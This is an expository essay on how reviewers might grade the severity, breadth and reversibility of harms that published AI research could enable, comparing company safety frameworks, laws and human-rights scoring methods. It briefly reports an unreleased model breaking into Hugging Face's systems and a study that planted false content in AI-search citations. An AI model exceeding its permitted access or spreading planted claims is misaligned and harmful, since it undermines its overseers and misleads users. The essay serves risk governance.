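# Grading the severity, breadth and reversibility of harms that published AI research could enable

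## What reviewers grade before an AI result is published

AI researchers publish most of what they find. A paper describes the method and its results, and may come with code that runs the method, a dataset, or a model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training and are what someone needs to run it. Since AI systems now do mathematics, the result may also be a proof, for example that a widely used cipher has a shortcut for breaking it. Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil-society groups, uses "publication" in its white paper *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) to cover preprints, blog posts and open-source code as well as journals and conferences.

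A hazard review assesses the harm that a research result could enable before it is published. The reviewers can let the authors publish everything, cut part of the work, delay it, share it with a few vetted people, or withhold it. They can also treat parts of one result differently. In its online guide for authors, Partnership on AI suggests that a team might publish an insight but withhold the trained model, or let people query the model through an interface that limits how often they use it. Authors who delay publication can wait until defences exist, release weaker versions first and watch how people use them, fix a date in advance, or hold the work until a rival group is about to publish something similar. A team that fears losing credit can post a cryptographic hash of the paper, a short string that later proves the text existed on that day.

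Companies already use the middle options for their models. In September 2026 Google gave only limited access to its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, instead of releasing it to the public, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Two months later Anthropic delayed a new model by six weeks to strengthen its safeguards against hacking, as Johnson reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). A company that runs a model on its own servers can still change or close it after release, but researchers lose that control over a paper on the day it is published.

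When research is not published in full, other researchers cannot check the withheld parts. An organisation can also overstate a danger to justify secrecy that serves its own interests, as Crootof (2019) pointed out in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*. Partnership on AI regards publishing as widely as possible as the responsible course for most research, and reserves omitting material or releasing it in stages for rare cases.

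### Severity, likelihood and what the paper adds

To choose among these outcomes, a reviewer has to know how bad the misuse would be, how likely it is, and how much the publication adds to what the public already knows. People easily confuse these three questions because a frightening paper tends to seem dangerous in all three respects.

*Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) uses voice cloning to trace the path from a capability to sustained misuse. A criminal must first know about the technique and believe that it will help. How hard it is to deploy then depends on the criminal's skills, whether the published papers and code are enough to reproduce it, and whether it fits into an existing operation such as a phone-scam business. The returns must also be good enough for the criminal to continue. The form of publication affects who can use the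 technique. Finished software serves people with little skill, detailed data or model files serve people with some, and the idea alone may be enough for a capable group that had not thought of it. These factors affect how likely a theft is, but not how badly it harms a person who loses their savings.

*Managing the Risks of AI Research* advises authors to focus on the marginal increase in capability from their own contribution, and to cite earlier work for the dangers that a whole field shares. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) offers a framework for assessing whether attackers or defenders gain more from a publication. Its factors include whether adequate defences are possible and whether outsiders would discover the same thing independently. The paper also warns against assuming that publishing AI research favours defenders just because disclosing software flaws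 often does.

The expected harm that publication adds is (p₁ − p₀) × S, where S is the severity of a misuse and p₀ and p₁ are its probabilities without and with publication. If the method is already in standard textbooks, p₁ equals p₀ and the paper adds no expected harm, however severe the misuse. If defenders learn more than attackers do, the difference is negative and publication makes people safer. A high severity grade is therefore not enough to judge a paper, but reviewers still need the grade because a one-in-a-million rise in probability matters for some harms and is negligible for others. The formula also requires S to be a quantity, which an ordinal scale does not provide because it ranks harms without measuring how much worse one level is than the next.

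What follows is about severity only.

### Severity, breadth and reversibility

Severity is how bad a harm would be if it happened, regardless of how likely it is. Breadth is how many people the harm reaches. Reversibility is how fully those people, or society, can recover. There is disagreement over whether breadth and reversibility are parts of severity or separate grades. Four invented cases, one each for weapons, cyber, fraud and privacy, show how a harm can rate high on one of the three and low on another.

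In a hypothetical weapons case, a team publishes a model that proposes toxic compounds, and an attacker uses it to release a gas in a railway station, killing three hundred people and injuring perhaps a thousand. The severity is the highest possible for those who die, but the breadth is modest. Some of the injured recover, while the deaths are irreversible.

Suppose a paper comes with code that finds flaws in hospital record systems, and a gang uses it to lock the records of forty hospitals for four days. About 60,000 patients have appointments postponed, and two die because surgeons cannot see their scans. Technicians restore nearly all the files from backups. A single grade for this event would have to cover both the postponed appointments and the two deaths.

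Criminals could commit fraud by using published voice-cloning code to imitate pensioners' grandchildren on the phone. If they took €400 from each of 200,000 people, the total loss would be €80 million, though few victims would be ruined. Banks could refund the money if victims noticed and reported the theft, but victims may take longer to trust phone calls again.

*Privacy.* Suppose a new matching method lets a data broker identify two million people from their anonymized psychiatric records. Most of them never find out, and some lose a job without learning why. A court could award damages for a lost job but couldn't make the diagnosis secret again.

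The gas attack ranks first on severity to the worst-off victim, and the privacy case ranks first on breadth. The fraud looks the easiest to reverse, while the exposed diagnoses are closer to the deaths in irreversibility than one might expect. The gas attack is a casualty-scale harm, meaning that a single event causes many deaths or grave injuries. The fraud is a diffuse harm, spread over many people in shares that are each small or hard to trace. A reviewer who has to put the four papers in one order must judge how to weigh these dimensions against each other, because no definition settles that.

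A grade for reversibility has to describe the harm, which may be reversible even when the publication is not. Crootof observed that researchers can always release work later but cannot take it back once it is out. Ovadya and Whittlestone called this the access ratchet, meaning that wider access to a technology generally cannot be undone. The voice-cloning code in the fraud case cannot be recalled, but a bank can reimburse each theft. Conversely, if the toxin model had run only on its makers' own servers, they could have switched it off within the hour, and the three hundred people would still be dead. Nearly every open publication is irrevocable, so that fact does little to distinguish one paper from another, although it does give a reviewer a reason to consider delaying publication.

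### How AI researchers came to ask

Machine-learning researchers had long expected one another to share their advances. Exceptions to this norm became a public dispute in 2019, after OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, found that the Montréal Declaration, a set of principles for responsible AI, already contained this conflict. One principle is that AI research should stay open to all. Another is that restricting access is prudent when misuse "endangers public health or safety and has a high probability of occurrence". The second principle is a rough hazard test, but because it requires harm to be both severe and likely, an improbable catastrophe would not trigger it.

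Whittlestone and Ovadya traced much of the disagreement over releasing AI research to different beliefs about the risks of misuse and concentrated power, whether holding work back achieves anything, and how soon more dangerous systems will arrive. They broke the release decision down into content, timing and distribution, and left it to others to say when each kind of release is right. They also quoted the factors that Google said it weighed before sharing research, which include scale but no way to measure it: "risk and scale of benefit vs downside, nature and uniqueness, and mitigation options".

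Crootof, a law professor, came closer to a grading scheme with a list of ten factors for deciding whether to publish. Magnitude covers both the damage and the number of those harmed. She lists likelihood, permanence and the chance of reversing or correcting the harm separately. She also asked whether a harm would be particularised or diffuse, and how to avoid underestimating a harm that is hard to measure. The factors have no levels or weights, so two reviewers could agree on all ten and still disagree about which of two papers is worse. Crootof noted that some researchers had proposed a numerical score, DREAD, which combines potential damage and the number of affected users with how reliable, easy and discoverable an attack is. Because the last three concern likelihood, the combined score can give a devastating but difficult attack the same total as an easy but minor one.

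In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required authors to add a statement of broader impact, and in 2021 it introduced a checklist. *Managing the Risks of AI Research* made six recommendations in May 2021. Two are for researchers, who should report more about their work, including its possible consequences, and make it normal to discuss them. Two are for research leaders, who should review consequences earlier and commend people who point out bad ones. The last two are for conferences and journals, which should judge how seriously authors have engaged with consequences and set up a separate review, with experts from several disciplines, to decide what to do about a risky paper.

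On the grading itself the white paper is candid about what is missing. It contains a suggestion that the field might sort research into risk levels, like the biosafety levels of the life sciences, and six factors that could push work into a higher one:

- making some activity vastly more scalable;
- involving vulnerable communities or protected characteristics;
- a significant advance in a contentious domain;
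- a radical departure from common designs;
- enabling the impersonation of people;
- applications that could infringe human rights or degrade institutions.

The white paper defines no levels, and the six factors measure different things. Scalability concerns breadth, infringed rights concern severity, and a radical new design indicates how much a paper adds. None of the six concerns whether the harm can be undone. The biosafety model also needs adapting before it fits a paper. As Ovadya and Whittlestone described it, each level prescribes how a laboratory must handle a microbe, from open bench work at level 1 to airlocks and special clothing at level 4, where Ebola belongs. Those precautions keep the hazard in a room, but a published method can't be contained that way, so a level for papers would have to govern release.

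According to the white paper, reviewers should not rely only on the severity that authors report, because authors who expect to be penalised for candour will understate the danger. Reviewers could also check a paper's possible effects against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, since people from different cultures weigh harms differently. Partnership on AI acknowledges in its online guide that there is still no taxonomy of harms.

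Conference paperwork has not filled the gap. A checklist question in *Beyond Disclosure* (2026), a legal paper on privacy harm from AI systems, concerns safeguards for data or models with "a high risk for misuse", but the guidelines printed under it don't define when a risk is high. The paper answers that the question does not apply because it releases no data or models and describes extraction techniques only in as much detail as earlier work had already published. That answer is reasonable, but it considers only what the paper adds and does not assess how bad the misuse would be.

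### A dual-use statement from 2026

Research is dual-use when it can serve harmful ends as well as good ones, and some authors now add a short statement about this. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied AI-search platforms, which look up web pages and write an answer with citations. The team used ordinary accounts to post articles about a made-up concept on sites that the platforms often cite. Eight of ten platforms cited the articles within seven days. The team then paid a marketing firm $14 for 13 posts on an invented research topic, and one platform cited one of them within an hour. These findings could help someone plant false claims in AI answers.

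The team gave three reasons for publishing anyway. First, firms already sell the service. Second, the measurements help defenders, who need them to set priorities, more than manipulators, who can buy the know-how. Third, without the measurements, researchers, platform developers and policymakers could not "assess the severity of the problem". In the terms of a hazard review, the team chose to publish with cuts, withholding its templates for generating posts and any other tools that would make misuse easier. It also reported its findings to all ten platforms.

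The statement is thoughtful, but it does not grade severity. Its first reason concerns what the paper adds, its second concerns who gains from it, and its third leaves severity for others to work out later. Elsewhere in the ethics section, the team implicitly ranks harms by explaining that it kept its experiments away from health, finance, elections, public safety and vulnerable people. A manipulator would not avoid those subjects, and a false claim about a cancer drug would do far more damage than one about leggings. The study also has evidence on reversibility. The team deleted its articles after the eleventh day of one experiment, but Doubao, an assistant from the Chinese company ByteDance, kept citing the deleted pages about the made-up concept through day fifteen, when the measurements stopped. Taking down a false page may therefore not stop the harm at once. The team reported this as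 a finding about search engines and did not consider it when weighing its own publication.

That statement assigns no grade, but reviewers could add one using any of four approaches. The first reserves the strictest review for catastrophes, defined by a threshold of deaths or money lost. The second, based on human rights, grades any harm by how grave it is for the people affected, how many they are and how far it can be put right. The third uses one set of levels for every class of harm, so that a reviewer can compare a gas attack with a leak of medical records. The fourth uses separate scales for weapons, cyber, fraud and privacy, on the grounds that deaths, broken systems, stolen money and lost secrets have no shared unit.

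## The view that the strictest review is for catastrophes only

Several AI companies reserve their strictest precautions for harms on the scale of a disaster, and lawmakers have begun to do the same. A reviewer of papers who followed them would first ask whether misuse of a result could kill or ruin more than a fixed number of people. Papers above that threshold would get the full hazard review, which could lead to delaying or withholding them, and the rest would get ordinary review. The existing thresholds were written for AI models, mostly for decisions to train and release them, rather than for papers. They are useful here because some of them put figures on severity, which the factor lists for research papers do not.

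### OpenAI's threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's own set of rules for deciding when a model needs extra safeguards before release. By severe harm OpenAI means that thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or that the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, in which a model speeds up AI research, including work on its own abilities. A capability joins the list if it creates a risk that meets five criteria, which OpenAI based partly on a framework of Meta's:

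1. *Plausible.* There is an identifiable causal path from frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, to the severe harm.
2. *Measurable.* OpenAI can build or borrow tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. *Severe.* At least one plausible scenario ends in harm above the threshold.
4. *Net new.* Nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of perpetrator, using tools available without frontier AI, for example those of 2021.
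5. *Instantaneous or irremediable.* People feel the harm at once, or it is "inevitable due to a lack of feasible measures to remediate".

A harm meets the criterion "instantaneous or irremediable" if either word applies. A nerve-gas attack qualifies because people die before anyone can respond, and slow contamination qualifies if nobody can clean it up. A power failure that costs $300 billion in two days would also qualify, even if engineers then repaired everything. A harm is excluded only if it builds up slowly and people can still put it right, however large it grows. The likely reason is that a company can watch for that kind of harm and change course, but has to prevent a sudden or permanent one in advance.

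OpenAI does not put a capability on its tracked list for severity alone. It keeps nuclear and radiological weapons on a secondary list for further study, although few harms are more severe.

OpenAI considers the deaths and dollars mainly when it chooses what to track. It then works out how each harm might come about and sets two levels of capability, High and Critical. A model is High for weapons if it gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or if it can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without a human. OpenAI expects that the spread of this ability could cause millions of deaths. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development. OpenAI's staff can therefore assess a new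 model by testing what it can do, without forecasting a death toll.

OpenAI is revising these rules. In the summer of 2026, one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early tests suggested that another model, Astra, might be Critical for cyberattacks. In response, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to build on the current framework and go beyond it. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported this as a rewrite. The planned changes concern safeguards during training, and the announcement gives no new figure for severe harm. The 2025 levels were still in use on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra the company's first Critical model for cybersecurity. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases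 for frontier AI training* showed that the company was still working on a framework for its newer training practices.

### A lower threshold for the law

OpenAI also has a second, much lower threshold. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, including the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, "arising from a single incident". In the first threshold, "thousands" of casualties means at least 2,000, which is forty times as many, and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, which is two hundred times as much. The two documents therefore imply different dollar values for a life.

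OpenAI has two thresholds because it wrote the two documents for different purposes. It wrote the newer one to meet legal duties, chiefly under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI gives its own view of the most serious risks, and it reserves the right to define catastrophic risk differently there. When it announced the legal document, OpenAI (2026) described the older framework as still "the foundation" of its approach. The figure of 50 deaths is therefore a legal minimum that OpenAI accepts, not a change in its view of what deserves the most attention.

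Under SB 53 itself, which California enacted in September 2025, a catastrophic risk must involve a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or escaped the control of its developer or user. A gas attack that killed 20 people and seriously injured 400 would meet the statute's casualty threshold but not the one in OpenAI's paraphrase, which covers only deaths.

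New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, set the threshold at 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damages. Later amendments brought its definitions close to California's. Company policy and law have influenced each other. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the companies' voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for the California and New York laws and the EU's AI Act.

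The lower legal figure does little to make OpenAI stricter. The two death thresholds differ forty-fold, but the top two tiers for weapons and cyberattacks in the *Frontier Governance Framework* repeat the High and Critical levels of the Preparedness Framework almost word for word, so the tests of what a model can do are practically the same. The main difference is that the governance framework also covers manipulation of public opinion. The figure would matter more to a reviewer of papers, because a paper often offers nothing to test and the reviewer has to decide from the estimate of harm.

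These thresholds are so high that all four invented cases from the previous section would fall below OpenAI's, and three would also fall below the legal one. The gas attack kills six times the legal figure, but even with the injured it falls short of OpenAI's "thousands". The hospital attack kills two people, and the phone fraud takes less than a tenth of the legal sum. The exposure of psychiatric records kills nobody, and most of what the patients lose is not property. A reviewer should grade the worst plausible misuse and not just one example, and a model that proposes toxic compounds could serve a larger attack than the one in the railway station. It is much harder to think of a misuse of the fraud and privacy papers that would cross either threshold.

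### Anthropic's refusal to give a number

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) gives no general figure for "catastrophic risk". It uses the term in its plain meaning, for the most severe potential harms, and lists existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples. Anthropic addresses SB 53's figures in separate compliance documents. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) similarly refers to harm at a severe scale in its capability levels for misuse, without specifying a number of deaths.

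Anthropic's policy gives no number for severity, only a comparison for novel chemical and biological weapons. It concerns those that could cause events with consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19, which killed more than seven million people by the official count. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic refers only to "serious potential for catastrophic damages."

Comparing a harm with an event that everyone lived through has an advantage over a count because it covers deaths, illness, closed schools and lost income together, without converting one into another. But the comparison is hard to apply to a harm that resembles the event in only one respect. Reviewers could reasonably disagree about an attack that killed 100,000 people and stopped trade between continents for a year. They could also disagree about whether to compare harms with the disease alone or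 to include everything governments did in response.

In practice Anthropic rarely has to settle such questions, because it too tests capabilities. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 placed the model above the level for known weapons but below the one for novel weapons, because its weaknesses limit its ability to stand in for scarce human experts. Anthropic had rewritten the novel-weapons level four months earlier to match the threat it had in mind more closely, according to its online version history (Anthropic, 2026).

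Anthropic did use figures in a confidential draft bill, which Politico obtained and TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) covered. Under the draft, a model could be blocked only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Using figures only in legislation is not necessarily inconsistent, because a company can apply a vague standard to itself and explain its reasoning afterwards, while a government that wants to stop a product needs a standard that the product's maker can contest.

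### The case for a high threshold

People who favor high thresholds argue partly that attention is scarce. OpenAI set a high threshold so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size. Anthropic wants its policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it gives the highest priority, rather than cover every obligation. Strict precautions also take substantial resources. The monitoring that OpenAI introduced in August 2026 inspects a model's internal activity at every step as it generates text, and uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model being monitored. The company also stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. Conferences have far fewer resources. A large one receives tens of thousands of papers, most reviewers are volunteers, and a proper hazard review may need a virologist or a specialist in industrial control systems. If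 a tenth of all submissions went to such specialists, they could not read any of them carefully.

The second argument is that rare, enormous losses can outweigh smaller, more likely ones. Suppose one paper raises the chance of a pandemic that kills five million people by one in 100,000, while another raises the chance of an attack that kills forty people by one in ten. The first paper adds fifty expected deaths and the second adds four. A reviewer who judges by likelihood will worry more about the second paper, and a catastrophe threshold corrects for this.

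The same arithmetic also counts against the threshold. Suppose a third paper makes it nearly certain that criminals will carry out forty attacks that kill ten people each. Its expected toll is close to four hundred, eight times that of the pandemic paper, yet none of the attacks comes near 50 deaths. Expected harm is a reason to give great weight to catastrophes, but anyone who wants to give lesser harms no weight has to rely on the argument from scarce attention.

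The remaining argument concerns measurement. In an early account of the problem, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung distinguished capability thresholds, which concern what a model can do, from risk thresholds, which set how much risk is too much. A risk threshold might require that a model not raise the chance of criminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. They found risk thresholds more principled but much harder to evaluate reliably, so they recommended using them to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. The Preparedness Framework has roughly this structure, except that it attaches no probability to its figure for severe harm.

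A fixed threshold for deaths may not make review much more a matter of measurement, because someone must still judge whether a given model or paper could lead to that many deaths. In February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed one of its thresholds for automated AI research, and that ruling this out took more subjective judgment than it would like. OpenAI describes its decisions as holistic judgments based on all the available evidence.

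A threshold can also cover harms other than mass death. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to define the point at which severe risks would become intolerable. Raman, Madkour and colleagues responded with proposals in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Their eight categories include weapons and cyberattacks, but also discrimination, toxic content and socioeconomic disruption, whose harm is often spread across many people. So one can accept the case for a fixed threshold and still reject the claim that only catastrophes belong above it.

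### Just below the line

Any threshold treats two nearly equal cases differently. With a line at 50 deaths, a paper that could enable an attack killing 51 people gets the strictest review and one that could enable an attack killing 49 does not. People accept the same defect in speed limits and voting ages because a clear rule is worth some unfairness at the edge. That justification is weaker here because a police officer can measure a car's speed to within a few kilometres an hour, but a reviewer's estimate of the deaths from a misuse that has never happened could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. For many papers, the level of review will therefore depend on who estimated the deaths.

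A margin of safety helps somewhat. OpenAI has treated models as crossing a capability threshold when it could not rule out that they had, even without direct evidence. A reviewer could likewise send a paper to full review whenever its plausible worst case might exceed the review threshold. This protects against underestimating harm, but it also sends many more papers to full review and uses up the attention that the high threshold was meant to save. Anthropic's plain-language standard has no sharp cutoff, but it gives reviewers no way to settle disagreements.

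A more serious difficulty is that people can learn about catastrophes from events far below the threshold. The Hugging Face break-in did not cause anything close to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but OpenAI halted some of its research and tightened its security because of it, and was right to. A reviewer who sorted papers only by the size of the harm might set aside a paper that enabled a modest harm but also showed how a much worse one could be brought about.

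### "A single incident"

The legal thresholds count only the harm from a single incident, for two good reasons. First, an incident has a date and a place, so investigators can ask what caused it and whether a model contributed materially. Second, if harm were added up across incidents, nearly every popular technology would eventually meet the thresholds. Email, for example, has surely helped criminals steal more than $1 billion over the years.

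The wording nevertheless excludes most of the harm a published method is likely to cause. Suppose the voice-cloning fraud grew until pensioners were losing €2 billion a year. A court might treat the campaign as a single incident if one gang made all the calls, but probably not if two hundred gangs had each taken the code from the same paper, even though the losses would be the same. The more widely a method spreads, the more separate incidents it causes and the smaller each one is likely to be, so a threshold with this wording would be least sensitive to the papers whose methods were easiest to copy.

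The Preparedness Framework has less of this problem. Its definition of severe harm doesn't require a single event, and its High levels refer to the frequency of terror attacks and the volume of cyberattacks, so a capability could qualify by making moderately bad events much more common. The total harm would still have to reach thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars, and the framework sets no period for counting it.

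### Lesser harms and other policies

The companies respond that a catastrophe policy is not their only policy. OpenAI points out that its other safety measures address many harms below the severe level. Anthropic assigns other concerns to its usage policy, which sets out what customers may do with its models, and to its research on societal impacts. There is evidence that these arrangements are in use. Anthropic's document on Claude Opus 5.5 also includes test results on child safety, mental health, surveillance, influence operations and election integrity, none of which depend on a count of deaths.

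Reserving the strictest review for catastrophes makes sense for a company, which has other ways to handle lesser harms. It can refuse a request, or notice that an account is making thousands of cloned voices and close it. A threshold that ignored fraud would do little damage if another team at the same company was watching for fraud. Once a paper is public, though, its authors can't ban users or read logs. If a conference or journal copied only the catastrophe threshold, lesser harms would be left to whatever other review it had, which may be no more than a checklist like the one at NeurIPS.

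### What a reviewer of papers would have to change

Reviewers first need a different baseline from OpenAI's. OpenAI decides whether a danger is new by comparing a model with the tools of 2021. That suits a company that wants to know how much frontier AI has changed the world, but a reviewer needs to know how much one paper changes it. The right comparison is with everything public on the day of submission, including what today's open models can already do. Against a 2021 baseline, a large share of the AI papers written in 2026 would look new and dangerous.

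SB 53 creates a related problem because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information a model gives if that information is publicly accessible elsewhere in substantially similar form. A paper can itself make the information accessible. If researchers published a recipe that models had until then refused to reveal, a model that repeated it would no longer count under the statute, and the law would not cover the paper either. A hazard review can therefore apply the exemption only to work that came before the paper under review.

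In many cases, reviewers would also have to rely on argument instead of testing. A company can put a model through hundreds of trials with novices and experts, and a reviewer can do something similar when a paper comes with weights or working code, but a mathematical proof can't be tested this way. The reviewer would have to write down the steps from the result to the harm, list the skills, materials and further discoveries needed at each step, and ask someone from the field whether the reasoning is sound. If OpenAI's requirement that a risk be measurable were kept unchanged, theoretical results would escape review altogether, including a proof that broke a widely used cipher.

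Reviewers should drop the condition that the harm come from a single incident. They could instead add up the harm from all the foreseeable uses of a method over a fixed period, say five years, and compare the total with the threshold. The choice of period would be arbitrary, but less so than a rule that gives less weight to harm from two hundred gangs than to harm from one.

Finally, the threshold would have to lead to different actions for papers than for models. The companies' frameworks mostly call for safeguards around a model, and OpenAI's requires the company to stop developing a Critical capability until adequate safeguards exist. Authors can also delay publication, but they cannot add safeguards afterwards. A reviewer who was unsure whether a result crossed the threshold would therefore have more reason than a company to delay it or withhold the working code.

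## The view that severity is gravity, breadth and remedy

A human-rights test grades a harm by what it does to each person before considering how many people it affects. Suppose researchers publish a method that identifies the writers of anonymous posts by their style, and a government uses it to find and jail eleven dissidents. Nobody dies or loses property, so the misuse falls far below OpenAI's threshold and the ones in state law. A reviewer using the human-rights test would still rank it near the top for severity, because eleven people lost their liberty over what they wrote.

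### The UN test

The test comes from the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, 31 principles on how governments and companies should prevent and remedy abuses connected with business. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed them in June 2011, and they create no new duties in international law. Under Principle 14, companies of every size have to respect human rights. A small company may use simpler procedures, but if it could do severe harm, it needs measures to match. The commentary defines severity: "Severity of impacts will be judged by their scale, scope and irremediable character."

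On this view, severity consists of scale, scope and irremediable character, but not likelihood. "Scale" means how serious the harm is, although in everyday English the word suggests numbers. "Scope" means how many people the harm reaches, and "irremediable character" is the extent to which nobody can put it right. In a hazard review, these correspond to gravity, breadth and reversibility, with less reversible harms counting as more severe.

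Under Principle 24, companies that cannot deal with every harm at once should start with the most severe harms and those that delay would make irremediable. Suppose a payments company discovers that it has underpaid its staff for a year and that a thief is moving customers' savings through an account the bank can still freeze. Even if the wages add up to more, there is good reason to have the account frozen first, because the staff can be paid next month, with interest, but the savings will be unrecoverable by evening. The rule about delay gives no priority to a loss that is already beyond repair, because acting sooner would not help.

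An unpublished paper is a little like that account, because its authors can still hold it back. The dissidents will not get back the years they spend in prison, so a reviewer following Principle 24 would review the matching method ahead of any paper whose misuse people could correct afterwards.

The commentary to Principle 24 also makes severity relative to the other harms a company has identified. A relative ranking is enough for a company deciding which harm to address first. At a conference, though, the same fraud paper would be the most severe submission in a year without weapons papers and an ordinary one in a year with them. The UN did not supply the fixed levels that reviewers would need for a grade to mean the same thing from year to year.

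### Turning the test into a score

An early attempt to supply them for AI came out of the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union. One of its committees turned to the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, for a way of assessing AI systems. The result was a proposal by Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021), in *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework*. They wrote it for teams that are about to build an AI system and need to know how much scrutiny and outside consultation the project calls for. For each harm the system might do, the team adds three numbers:

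risk index = gravity + breadth + likelihood

The first number comes from a table of four levels, which in shortened form are:

| Gravity | Points | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 4 | Loss of life or liberty, irreversible injury, loss of a whole community's welfare, harm to the biosphere |
| Critical | 3 | Significant and enduring damage to dignity, autonomy, or physical, psychological or moral integrity |
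| Serious | 2 | Temporary damage of the same kinds, or harm to the information environment |
| Moderate or minor | 1 | Interference with rights that does no such damage |

Breadth scores 0.5 points for up to 10,000 people, 1 for up to 100,000, 1.5 for up to a million and 2 for more. Likelihood scores range from 1 for unlikely to 4 for very likely. The total ranges from 2.5 to 10. A total of 5 or less is low risk, 5.5 to 6 is moderate, 6.5 to 7.5 is high, and 8 or more is very high.

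Here a single death is enough for a harm to count as "catastrophic", which is very different from the word's meaning in the companies' policies. Leslie and colleagues add the numbers instead of multiplying them because they regard the levels as roughly logarithmic, with each step up standing for a multiplication. Each half point of breadth stands for about ten times as many people, so moving up one level of gravity adds as much to the score as affecting about a hundred times as many people.

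For example, a paper might describe a matching method that lets a data broker identify two million people from anonymized psychiatric records. Exposing a diagnosis does lasting damage to a person's dignity and private life, so a reviewer might grade the harm as critical, which scores 3 points. The harm affects more than a million people, which adds 2 points and brings severity to 5. If the reviewer thinks the misuse is possible but not probable, likelihood adds 2 more, for a total of 7, which is high risk.

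A hazard review grades severity separately from likelihood, so the score to use for the exposed records is their severity score of 5. The gas attack in the railway station scores 4.5, with 4 for gravity and 0.5 for its 1,300 victims. Under this rule, the exposed records count as a more severe harm than the attack, which kills three hundred people.

Part of the trouble is that the score of 5 combines the gravity of the harm to the worst-off with the total number of people affected. Most of the two million never learn that a broker has identified them. A careful reviewer could score two harms separately. If 5,000 people lose their jobs and struggle for years to find another, that is critical harm to a small group and scores 3.5. The exposure, if the reviewer counts it as serious, scores 4 for all two million. Both scores are now below the gas attack's. But a reviewer who believes that exposure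 lastingly degrades even people who never hear of it will score it 5 again. The table allows this, so the order of the two papers depends on how one reviewer reads the word "enduring".

Leslie and colleagues score each harm separately, but their preliminary score uses one estimate of the people affected for the whole system. The team considers whether that estimate is right for each harm only at a later stage, with the people who might be harmed. They present the early score as provisional, and it is easy to get wrong. They describe a serious, likely harm to at most 10,000 people as high risk, although their own rule gives it a score of 5.5, which is moderate.

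The breadth bands are also too coarse for weapons, because one death and ten thousand deaths both score 4.5. This may not be a serious problem in a first review of software for a benefits office, where the number of users matters more than the number of deaths. But a reviewer of a paper on toxins would need more bands at the lower end.

Leslie and colleagues give reversibility no separate points in this score and leave it for the later stage, where the team discusses it with the people affected. But the gravity levels already distinguish irreversible, enduring and temporary damage, so a reviewer who added a separate grade for reversibility might count permanence twice.

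### HUDERIA

The method that the Council of Europe eventually adopted does not prescribe a formula. The Council's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) is non-binding guidance for assessing what an AI system could do to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council's ministers approved the method in February 2025 and the first set of supporting materials a year later. A team first studies the system and the setting where people will use it. The team may then consult those who could be harmed, assess each harm in more detail, and plan how to prevent or repair it.

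For every possible harm and every group affected, the team considers scale, scope, reversibility and probability. It can combine them using arithmetic, a matrix, fixed rules or judgment. The Council of Europe suggests only that any method may consider both grave harm to a few people and slight harm to many.

HUDERIA's additions are mostly in the definitions. Scope includes how many people the harm affects now, how long it lasts and whether it will reach people in the future. Teams also consider what share of a group is exposed. A method that identified 3,000 people would look narrow in a country of fifty million, but if those people were most of a small religious minority, that group would be heavily exposed.

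Reversibility is the degree to which people can return to their earlier situation "or equivalent". The phrase "or equivalent" includes compensation, such as a bank's refund after the voice-cloning fraud. A refund restores some people's situation more fully than others'. A pensioner who had to borrow at high interest after the theft may still be in debt after receiving the refund. The same paper can therefore enable harm that is reversible for most victims but lasting for the poorest.

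### Systemic risk in the EU's code

The European Union has its own rules for companies that make the most advanced models. These companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code published on 10 July 2025, according to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

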